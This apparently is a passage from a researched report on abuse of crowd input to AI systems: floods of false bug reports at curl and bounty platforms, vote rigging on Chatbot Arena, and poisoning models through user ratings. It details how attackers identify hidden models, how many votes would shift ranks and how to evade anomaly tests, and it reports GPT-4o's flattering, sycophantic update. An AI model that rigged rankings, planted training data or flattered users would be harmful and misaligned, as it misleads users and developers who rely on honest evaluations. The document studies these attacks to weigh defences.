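These restrictions would not have made anyone at Cline read Khan's warning. To address that, Cline promised to monitor its security address and GitHub's private reports, and to set deadlines for answering them. One encouraging sign came in May 2026, when the security company Oasis disclosed a severe, unrelated flaw in another Cline product. An Oasis employee said Cline had "responded very quickly", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

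## False reports that overwhelm the people who check them

Cline's staff left one true warning unanswered for weeks, but even a team that answers promptly can miss true reports if it receives more false ones than it can check. The fullest public record of this problem comes from curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, estimates in *The pressure* that there are perhaps thirty billion copies of it in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project doesn't make AI models, but it took reports through HackerOne, as Anthropic does, and paid for the valid ones.

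### How curl's reports changed

curl's bounty began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Before 2025, over 15 per cent of reports turned out to describe a vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent while the number of reports doubled, as Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* recounts. The number of genuine reports must therefore have fallen too. If 100 reports in 2024 contained 15 vulnerabilities, 200 reports in 2025 contained fewer than ten. Stenberg suggests that researchers may already have found the easiest ones.

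By mid-2025 about a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", according to Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. They use the term for generated text that reads well but gets the facts or the reasoning badly wrong. Obvious slop can't account for the whole decline, because removing a fifth of the reports would have raised a 5 per cent rate only to about 6 per cent. Stenberg presumed that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, but less visibly.

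Seven experienced maintainers handled curl's reports. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four a week that September. At that pace, if 5 per cent were valid, the team would see a real vulnerability about every six weeks. Three or four people had to check each report, which took between half an hour and three hours on average, according to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). Reports also came in bursts, with seven arriving within 16 hours in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that some of those seven described real bugs but none described a vulnerability.

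curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub, where far fewer arrived. The team disliked GitHub's reporting tool, partly because it couldn't publish rejected reports there or discuss a report out of the reporter's sight. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the bounty. By April the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, as Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported, and many more of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs.

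| Period | Payment | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Fairly stable | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About twice the 2024 rate | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer | No figure given |
| March to May 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% in April |

The recovery made the team's work harder. In May Stenberg said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. Because the valid share was the same as in 2024, the team had 60 to 75 vulnerabilities to fix for every 15 two years earlier, and at least 340 other reports to assess for every 85.

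curl then closed its reporting channel from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, told people with an emergency to wait until August or buy a support contract, since paying customers would still get help. The maintainers needed the rest, but the announcement also told attackers when curl would be slowest to learn of a new fault.

The number of reports rose again in the autumn. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described several days with about ten new reports each. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report anything below "high" severity publicly on GitHub, where volunteers can help assess and fix it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below that level, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

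By this time, made-up faults were a small part of the problem, and Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* that they have practically disappeared since the spring. curl received 45 findings at once after joining a programme in which the AI developer Anthropic scans important open-source software. On 14 November the team considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. Another 25 arrived shortly before a release in December, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* says the team postponed them.

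### Whether ending payment solved curl's problem

Stenberg ended the bounty to remove the incentive for careless reports, and those reports stopped. But curl changed platforms on the same day, and he told Computer Weekly that leaving HackerOne had "an immense impact" on the number of reports. Reporters' tools were also improving. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), several bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February 2026, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

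HackerOne's data for 2025 showed no meaningful rise in false reports at comparable open-source projects that also paid for reports, including Ruby, Node and Rails. This suggests that money wasn't the main cause of the rise at curl. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the explanation, but he can't say why curl was affected more than the others.

Events after March also suggest that the tools explain the better reports. curl received twice as many reports as in 2025 without paying for any of them. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from 27 other projects said they were seeing the same trend. The poll was informal, but the projects included Ruby, which had been paying bounties in 2025. So curl's decision can hardly explain the general improvement.

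Some bounty programs still received many bad reports despite better tools. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's security bounty, received more than four times its usual number of reports during three weeks of that March. Most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase" in poor reports. People with weak tools or little skill were evidently still sending reports to programs that might pay them.

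The most likely explanation is that better tools led to curl's good reports and the lack of a reward helped deter bad ones. A fairer test would compare similar projects over the same months, some with a bounty and some without.

### What the platforms and AI developers report

Bugcrowd's figure covers all its clients, so it doesn't show how many of the false reports went to OpenAI. Google said it paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, more than double the amount four years earlier, but that money went to successful reports. GitHub, which sells AI coding tools, has said that many of the reports it receives come without a demonstration, assume an unrealistic attack or concern problems that its rules already exclude, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*.

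HackerOne's experience resembles curl's after March. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payments to researchers rose 26 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Ng notes that reports rose 22 per cent between the second and third quarters. HackerOne (2026) says that the number of valid reports still open also grew, by 131 per cent from 2024 to 2026, although its customers took 61 per cent less time to resolve critical ones. HackerOne sells services for handling such backlogs, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but curl's maintainers describe the same problem.

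### A team that can read 100 reports a week

Suppose a team can read 100 reports a week and receives 100, of which 15 are genuine, so it finds all 15. Somebody then adds 300 false reports that look no different from the others. If the team picks 100 of the 400 at random, each genuine report has a one-in-four chance of being read, and the team finds 3.75 genuine reports on average.

The team could find more genuine reports by first reading those from people who have sent valid ones before. Suppose these people sent 40 of the original 100 reports, including ten of the genuine ones. The team reads all 40, finds those ten, and has time to read 60 of the 360 reports from newcomers. Only five of those 360 are genuine, so it finds 0.83 more on average.

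| How the team chooses 100 of 400 reports | Found from known reporters, of 10 | Found from newcomers, of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Known reporters first | 10 | 0.83 | 10.83 |
| Known reporters first, but 60 of the added false reports come from people with a good record | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Sorting by record nearly triples the number of genuine reports the team finds, but it lowers the chance that a newcomer's report is read from one in four to one in six. The pharmacist with the dosing error would count as a newcomer, as would anyone who reports anonymously. In the last row, an attacker prepares by sending a few valid reports from several accounts. False reports from those accounts then take up all the remaining time, and the team reads nothing from newcomers.

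curl's dealings with AISLE, a company that searches software for faults with AI, show how valuable a record can be. After AISLE had sent good reports for months, Stenberg asked it to review curl's code. AISLE (2026) says that curl accepted 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August, and that it found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. The figures come from a press release, though it also quotes Stenberg praising the company's accuracy. Few people who notice a fault in a chatbot could build up a record like that.

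### Why people send false reports

The people behind the known floods seem mostly to have wanted money. According to curl's notice, the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. But some senders probably believed their reports. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, described three groups to the Financial Times: amateurs trying out AI, experienced researchers whose AI agents had misled them, and skilled developers who had automated the whole process from scanning to submission. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* also reports that many researchers hadn't realised how much work they were causing and changed their habits once they knew.

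Ding and colleagues compare the burden to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. The reports have a similar effect, but that doesn't establish that anyone wanted to keep genuine reports from being read.

A flood of false reports meant to hide a real fault would probably look different from one sent by bounty hunters. It might start around the time of a genuine report and stop once somebody had exploited the fault. Many of the false reports might concern the same part of the product as the genuine one, so that a hurried reviewer closes the genuine one as a duplicate. The senders would have little reason to argue over a rejection or ask for payment, whereas curl's reporters often argued at length. The strongest evidence would be proof that whoever controlled the accounts sending the false reports was also exploiting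 the fault.

None of the floods described here is known to have served that purpose. Stenberg blames the flood at curl on money and careless use of AI, and the press accounts of Bugcrowd and Nextcloud don't suggest concealment.

An attacker could also benefit from a flood of reports that other people started. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, HackerOne's chief executive warns that urgent findings get buried among plausible reports that lead nowhere. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone findings without fully verifying them because they lack time. Someone exploiting a fault at such an organisation might have weeks before anyone looked at a report of it.

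### Comparing the remedies

Ending bounty payments is simple and costs nothing, but it removes a reason for skilled people to spend days on a difficult fault. curl was better placed than most projects to end them, because AI companies were keen to examine such well-known software without a bounty. Ending payments also does nothing to stop someone who floods a team with false reports to hide a fault, since that person never wanted the reward.

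A deposit makes people pay for sending false reports. If the reward is $1,000 and a careless sender has a 2 per cent chance of getting it, a report is worth $20 on average, so a $50 deposit would make it unprofitable. A researcher with a 50 per cent chance would still send one. But 300 false reports would cost an attacker only $15,000, which they might be willing to pay to hide a valuable fault. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with genuine reports wouldn't pay.

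The developers of Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana cryptocurrency network, introduced a harsher version in October 2026. As Ng describes, anyone who wants a reward must destroy one unit of the currency for each report, even if the report proves to be a duplicate. An honest researcher can therefore lose money if someone else reported the same problem first. The rule applies to reports that seek a reward, so it may not deter an attacker who doesn't ask for one.

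Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as many. HackerOne began requiring them in the third quarter of 2026. These checks wouldn't stop somebody from sending 300 reports under one verified name, so a team also needs a limit on reports per person. If the team limited the total number of reports instead, an attacker could use up the limit with false ones and shut out everyone else. To avoid deterring people who fear retaliation, a platform can verify a reporter's name without passing it on to the developer.

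The most useful requirement for reports of security faults is probably a demonstration that the reviewer can repeat. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells newcomers to prepare a working proof of concept before they submit. This requirement applies regardless of who the reporter is or whether AI wrote the report. Rejecting AI-assisted reports would be a mistake, since every recent report to curl has involved AI and many describe real faults. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers the company's bounty for WordPress software, where the share of reports in which the reporter disclosed using AI rose from 16 per cent in late November 2025 to about 66 per cent the following spring.

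Suppose a demonstration rule in the earlier example removed nine in ten of the 385 false reports. Suppose it also removed three of the 15 genuine ones, because some honest people can't produce a demonstration. The team could read all of the roughly 50 remaining reports and find 12 genuine faults, slightly more than it would find by sorting on reporters' records. These proportions are invented, but they show how a rule that loses some genuine reports can still help the team find more faults.

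Demonstrations are becoming easier to make, though. Stenberg says a once-difficult part of a reporter's work now takes "just a prompt or two". AI tools also find combinations of settings that do make curl misbehave but that nobody is likely to use, so a person still has to decide whether the fault matters. A chatbot may give a harmful answer to the same question only once in twenty attempts, so a reviewer who tried the pharmacist's question once might wrongly reject her report. Developers could ask her for the exact conversation, which would be easy for her to send, and repeat it many times at little expense.

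Automated sorting saves the most labour. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, says its AI triages 70 per cent of reports without a human. It received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, so if 1 per cent of these automated decisions were wrong, about 43 reports a month would be misjudged. HackerOne automatically closes only clear cases, such as spam and duplicates. Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general-purpose model can't triage reliably without information about the product and its known false alarms. Human reviewers still make the final decision at Splunk, the software company that published his article.

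A model that reads reports is also vulnerable to prompt injection, as Cline discovered, and a persuasive report might get a higher severity score than it deserves. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend software that tests a report's claims instead of judging how it reads. The software would have to run strangers' demonstrations on an isolated computer, as with any other attachment.

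## Votes that shift a public ranking of models

A vote for the better of two chatbot answers is harder to check than a bug report, because the vote records only a preference, while a reviewer can try to reproduce a reported fault. Chatbot Arena, a website, ranks AI models using millions of these votes from the public. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023, and a company called Arena now runs it. Two studies from January 2025 found that dishonest voters could move a model up or down the ranking, at least in simulations.

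### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types in a question, and the site shows answers from two randomly chosen models without naming them. After the visitor votes for one answer, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't count.

Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

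R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. The predicted probability is therefore 1/1.56, or 64 per cent. A 400-point lead gives 91 per cent, and equal ratings give 50 per cent.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the site at first used a method from chess to adjust the two models' ratings after each vote. The site later switched to the Bradley-Terry method, which calculates all the ratings together to best fit the whole record of votes.

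A false vote changes a model's rating more when the model has few votes. Suppose a new model has won 500 of 1,000 contests against equally rated opponents. One hundred false votes in its favour would raise its rating by about 32 points. If it had won 10,000 of 20,000, the same hundred votes would add less than 2 points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking, though most models collect more. An earlier version of that policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also mentioned showing new models more often. This helps the site rate new models sooner, but it would also make them easier for an attacker to find while their ratings are easiest to change.

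Which model ranks first can depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model by removing two votes from a set of 57,477. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. An outsider can't delete votes, and the researchers had searched for the two that mattered most. Still, the result shows that first and second place were practically tied.

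### How a voter can recognise a hidden model

Arena hides the models' names so that voters can't favour a company they like. This works for ordinary voters, but it depends on nobody being able to identify a model from its answer. Models' answers have patterns, such as frequently used words or a typical length, and a computer can learn these from examples.

Chatbot Arena's developers helped researchers from Google and several universities test this assumption in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The team collected answers from 22 models and trained simple programs, called classifiers, to tell whether an answer came from a particular model. Classifiers that counted words were right more than 95 per cent of the time for most models on the most revealing kinds of question. Those that used only an answer's length were right roughly 70 per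 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers could also ask a model who it was, but Arena already discarded votes where an answer revealed a model's name.

Min and colleagues tested their classifier on the harder task of naming which of 25 models had written an answer. It was right about 79 per cent of the time, and the correct model was in its top five about 97 per cent of the time. The team also collected 360 answers by three models from Chatbot Arena, and the classifier named the right model for 91 per cent of them.

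These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be easier or harder to tell apart. A company that wanted to promote its own model would have less need of a classifier, because it could keep a record of its model's answers.

### How many votes it took

The joint study estimated the number of false votes using an offline copy of the ranking and about 1.7 million real votes, so it didn't affect the public site. It assumed that the attacker recognised the target 95 per cent of the time, voted only when the target seemed to be present, and faced no defences.

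| Change in rank | False votes | Contests the attacker had to open |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The study's headline figure of roughly a thousand votes understates the attacker's work, because the attacker has to submit a question in each contest to find out whether the target model is in it. With 129 models and two places in each contest, a given model appears about once in 65 contests. The number of votes needed also varied widely, from 163 to 3,125 to move a model one place within the top five.

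Min and colleagues looked for a way to use the other 64 contests. They also worked offline, with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, and first considered an attacker who knew every model's identity and had no other voters to contend with. After 20,000 contests, an attacker who supported the target only when it appeared had raised it by about four places on average, while one who chose every vote to help the target had raised it by about ten. They say that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but they count every contest as a vote, so their figures are comparable to those in the right-hand column of the table.

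Their more realistic test used 25 models and about 23,000 votes on questions in English. The attacker had to rely on the imperfect classifier while other people also voted. Four target models rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting history, and by three when the attacker had only the public ratings. When an attacker recognised the target perfectly but voted only for it, the target rose by fewer than two places.

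Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results, but this also helps attackers rehearse. Withholding the data would have reduced the attacker's gain by about two places in this simulation, but it would also have made honest audits harder.

### Why contests without the target matter

An attacker can raise a model's rank without voting for it. The simplest way is to vote against the model ranked just above it. If that higher-ranked model loses enough contests to weak opponents, its rating falls and the target moves up.

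The second way depends on how the Bradley-Terry method links the ratings. Suppose the target has met only one opponent and beaten it in 64 of 100 contests. The best fit puts the target 100 points above that opponent. If false votes in the opponent's contests with other models then raise its rating by 20 points, the target's rating also rises by 20 points, because its old wins now count as wins over a stronger model. A real model has met many opponents, so the effect of each vote is much smaller, though not zero.

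Min and colleagues tested this by keeping the target model out of the new contests. It still rose five or six places, while an attacker who waited for it to appear had no effect. A site that looks for suspicious votes only on the rising model could therefore miss the attack.

### What the defences cost

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* adds up an attacker's expenses as follows:

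Total cost = (number of accounts × price of an account) + (number of contests × price of a contest) + cost of the classifier

The researchers estimate that the classifier costs $440. Without defences, that is nearly the whole cost of the attack, because the attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per contest.

Requiring a login makes each account more expensive for an attacker to obtain. Most honest users already have an email address or a phone number, so logging in is little trouble for them, although some may leave or ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit, which caps how much one account can do in a given time, increases the number of accounts an attacker needs. If the limit allowed 50 contests per account, an attacker would need 900 accounts to reach the 45,000 contests required to move the second-placed model to first. The limit has to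 be high enough for enthusiastic voters, and an attacker can use each account up to that same limit.

Bot checks such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, make each contest between models more expensive to manipulate. But an attacker can pay a service to solve them, and they also slow down honest voters.

A site could also ignore votes on questions that someone has already asked. The researchers estimated that preparing a classifier for each new question would cost about $2.20, which comes to $99,000 for 45,000 contests. That estimate may be far too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on questions it hadn't seen.

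Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards surprising votes. In the strictest version, the site threw out a vote if the losing model had been expected to win more than 70 per cent of the time. The attacker who chose every vote still gained six or seven places. The filter would also distort the ranking, because a model with a 70 per cent chance of winning should lose 30 per cent of the time, and removing those genuine losses would make it look better than it is.

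### Checking whether an account votes like other people

In a fake-account attack, each account may look harmless while the group moves the ranking. The joint study proposed a statistical test that compares an account's votes with those of ordinary users. The test flags the account if an ordinary user would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing a voting record at least as unusual.

A simplified example shows why the test needs many votes. Suppose ordinary users prefer the target in half of its contests, and the attacker always votes for it. The attacker needs 700 such votes, about the number that moved the second-placed model to first.

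| Votes per account, all for the target | Chance that an ordinary user does the same | Flagged | Accounts needed for 700 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | No | 234 |
| 6 | 1.6% | No | 117 |
| 7 | 0.8% | Yes | 100 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | Yes | 35 |

With 117 accounts, the attacker could cast all 700 votes without the test flagging any account. An attacker willing to open twice as many contests would need only 59 accounts for the same effect. Each account could vote for the target in 18 of 24 contests without being flagged, because an ordinary user has a 1.1 per cent chance of voting for it at least that often. This would give the target six more votes than an ordinary user would on average, while voting for it in six out of six contests gives it only three more.

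Making the test stricter would only partly solve the problem. If 100,000 honest users each voted in seven contests involving the target, about 780 of them would choose it every time and lose their votes. The site's operators also don't know which model an attacker supports. To check all 129 while keeping the overall risk of flagging an honest account to about 1 per cent, they would have to wait for 14 votes in a row instead of seven.

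The full test also uses votes on other models. It caught simulated attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but attackers who copied the public ranking in those contests could easily avoid detection. The researchers suggested publishing slightly wrong ratings so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Adding more noise to the ratings catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to rank models.

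Min and colleagues found that when their attacker cast ordinary votes about 20 per cent of the time, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent, and the attacker lost less than 15 per cent of the gain in rank.

A site can recover some of the lost evidence by testing accounts together if they share a network address or signed up at the same time. That wouldn't help much against an attacker who pays real people to vote. According to the joint study, stopping a well-funded attacker entirely would be almost impossible, so the realistic aim is to make rigging cost more than it is worth.

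### Arena in late 2026

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated on 20 November 2026, still describes the same basic contest, in which users compare two anonymous answers, vote, and then learn which models wrote them. Visitors can still try the site without an account. As of April, Arena required a login for several other features, gave account holders higher limits and refused temporary email addresses at sign-up.

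Arena limits how often people can use each model and the site as a whole, partly to prevent automated use. But it needs votes, and tells users they can cast as many as they like. In August, Arena was trying out a daily usage allowance that didn't count contests between text or coding models. This exemption encourages honest people to vote, but also removes one possible obstacle for an attacker.

Arena now uses a form of the statistical defence. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns on 17 September 2025. The changelog describes these votes as arbitrary, which suggests that careless voters were at least part of the problem. In January 2026 the site began applying its checks for revealed names and poor data more consistently, and the rankings barely changed.

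In May 2026, Arena started counting votes from the 10 per cent of one-to-one chats that it was already turning into contests between two random models. This may have made rigging harder as a side effect, because one-to-one chat requires a login, users can't choose when a contest will appear, and the extra votes dilute false ones. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, and it corrected for both biases. Such a correction works because many voters share the bias, so it wouldn't remove the effect of a few accounts secretly working together.

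No campaign to rig Arena's votes seems to be publicly documented. In January 2025, the site's developers said they knew of no attempts. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would look much like ordinary voting, and Arena didn't say how many votes its new filter removed.

3D Arena is a smaller site that ranks models that generate three-dimensional objects. Its operator, dylanebert, reported in *Preventing cheating* that some users had tried to skew votes against certain models. The site had recently begun to require authentication for voting, but that evidently wasn't enough, so the operator also excluded those users from the count. The short notice doesn't give the number of people involved or their motives.

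### What a high rank is worth

Developers use the ranking as publicity. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, Demis Hassabis of Google said when he presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 that it led every leaderboard on LMArena, now called Arena. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies and gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models, which they can use to improve those models. A company could therefore gain from a false rank, although it would risk a scandal if anyone traced the votes back to it.

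Companies also have safer ways to improve their position. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta didn't need false votes, because real people preferred the answers. Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena now requires developers who want an early public score to confirm in writing that they will release the same model.

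A developer can also test several unreleased versions privately and release the one that scores best. Some of that version's lead may be luck, just as the highest of ten dice rolls is likely to be above average. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study critical of this practice, called for a limit on the number of versions and for all results to stay visible, as The Decoder reported. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected at least one of the study's claims as unsupported by evidence. Arena still allows several versions, but since September 2025 it has marked scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. This is a sensible fix because a lucky score is unlikely to repeat with new voters.

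Even without manipulated votes, first place in a public ranking is weak evidence that a model is safe. Voters compare two answers to a question they chose, and few will test whether a model can help someone break into a network. Those who do ask for something dangerous may prefer the model that helps over the one that refuses. Voters also can't reliably judge facts they don't know. A parent might prefer a clear, friendly answer about a child's medicine without noticing that it gives twice the correct dose.

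Rare failures hardly affect the rating. Suppose a model that would otherwise win half its contests gives a dangerous answer in one contest out of a thousand, and voters always notice and choose its opponent. Its share of wins would fall from 50 per cent to 49.95 per cent, which would lower its rating by about a third of a point. A safety team would consider that failure rate alarming if the model had millions of users.

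On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to track failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have completed a task. The index is more relevant to safety than a preference vote. But the sessions still come from users, so someone with many accounts might be able to stage requests that make a particular agent look unreliable.

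## User ratings that retrain the model

Ratings that people give inside a chatbot can change the model itself, because developers train on some of them, whereas votes on Arena mostly affect a model's reputation. In 2025, researchers at MIT and IBM tested what an attacker could do by only writing messages and rating the replies. In small models, the attacker could plant false claims and a bad coding practice that affected later answers to ordinary questions.

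### How a rating becomes training data

When someone presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer may keep the whole conversation along with the rating. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, even for business customers whose chats it excludes by default, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* An attacker who rates an answer can therefore also submit their own text as potential training data.

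Meta described the next steps in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. Only about 0.1 per cent of answers received one. The team built a training set of one million examples in which 10 per cent had a heart, so an answer with a heart was about a hundred times more likely to be included than one without.

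The team noticed that people rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. It tried to filter out examples that would make the model less safe, but this helped only slightly, so it kept hostile examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to counteract them.

Meta used these examples to train a reward model, which estimates how likely an answer is to receive a heart. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each question, and training made the best-scoring one more likely. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety. Meta then tested the retrained versions on real users.

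OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal when training an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

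Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, among other things. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users liked it. Nobody attacked OpenAI in this case, but if false ratings had caused the fault, a release test that relied on users' approval could have missed it too.

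In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and checks that it hasn't become worse before releasing it. Cursor can complete the whole cycle in about five hours.

In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how it filters ratings, how much weight it gives them, or whether one user account can contribute hundreds. It is also unclear how long OpenAI has trained on ratings, because its first statement about the update, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described them as an ordinary part of teaching its models, while the later one called the reward signal an addition. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

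### What the attacker's ratings changed

Earlier experiments in poisoning preference data, such as Baumgärtner and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* (2024), typically assumed an attacker who could write both the question and the model's answer. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues studied an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user.

The team mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. The team trained both models with KTO, a method that learns from individual good-or-bad ratings, like those from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In the standard experiment, 200 of the 2,000 ratings came from the attacker, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users.

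The team then tested the retrained model without the attacker's messages. Some questions gave the model two answers to choose from, and others were open-ended.

| What the attacker planted | Chose the planted answer, of two | Gave it in a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal exists | 5% before, 51–65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No lasting effect |
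| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The free answers matter more in practice, because people rarely give a chatbot two options and ask it to pick one. For the animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary run where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the planted content appeared in 16 per cent of free answers. An outsider is unlikely to supply half of a large developer's ratings.

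The coding result is more worrying because it appeared in free-form answers after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. Insecure code also usually works, so a programmer might not notice the missing check.

Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while honest ratings on other subjects barely counteract them. They also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples in the training data, not their share.

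The attack was much weaker with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers. *LLM Hypnosis* reports an effect of 11 per cent on the two-answer questions and 5 per cent on free answers, and describes this as comparable to the effect with KTO. That seems to overstate the DPO result, even though it is unclear whether the 11 per cent is a rate or an increase.

A developer might not notice any of this in its usual tests. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, because the attack affected only a few subjects.

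### How a rating carries over to other conversations

User ratings can teach a model something false. Users can reward only what the model has already said, but it will say false things in the right setting, such as a story or a game. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a character insists that a harmless spider is deadly, and then presses thumbs-up. The user may simply have liked the story, but the rating applies to the whole answer, including the claim about the spider.

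KTO measures how far training has changed the chance of an answer:

r = log(probability after training / probability before training)

If the chance of an answer rises from 5 to 10 per cent, r is the natural log of 2, or about 0.69. A thumbs-up raises r and a thumbs-down lowers it. The calculation does not include whether the answer is true or why the model gave it.

The formula applies to one conversation, but the model uses the same parameters (its internal settings) in every conversation. Changing them to make a sentence more likely in a game can also make it more likely elsewhere, especially in conversations that resemble the game. In the experiment with the made-up animal, the effect rose from 51 to 65 per cent when the attacker's message also contained the kind of question an ordinary user might ask.

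The model also has to give the answer sometimes but not always, because a user can't reward an answer that never appears, and the model learns very little from a reward for one it always gives. Hillel and colleagues tested whether a user could bring this about. GPT-5 produced the planted statement 43 per cent of the time, Qwen 47 per cent and Zephyr 68 per cent. The team didn't retrain GPT-5, so its result shows only that a much stronger model would also produce the statement some of the time.

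### What would weaken the attack in a real product

The experiment left out several parts of a developer's process. A script assembled the training records and assigned the ratings, so nobody had to get hundreds of ratings through a live product. The team also trained the model directly on the ratings.

With a method like Meta's, the false ratings would first have to distort the reward model. The chatbot would then have to generate the planted content itself, as one of four answers to an ordinary question, before the reward model could score it highly. These answers would almost never mention a made-up animal, but they might include insecure code, because models already write it occasionally. Meta's reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it probably wouldn't pass on a specific false fact very well.

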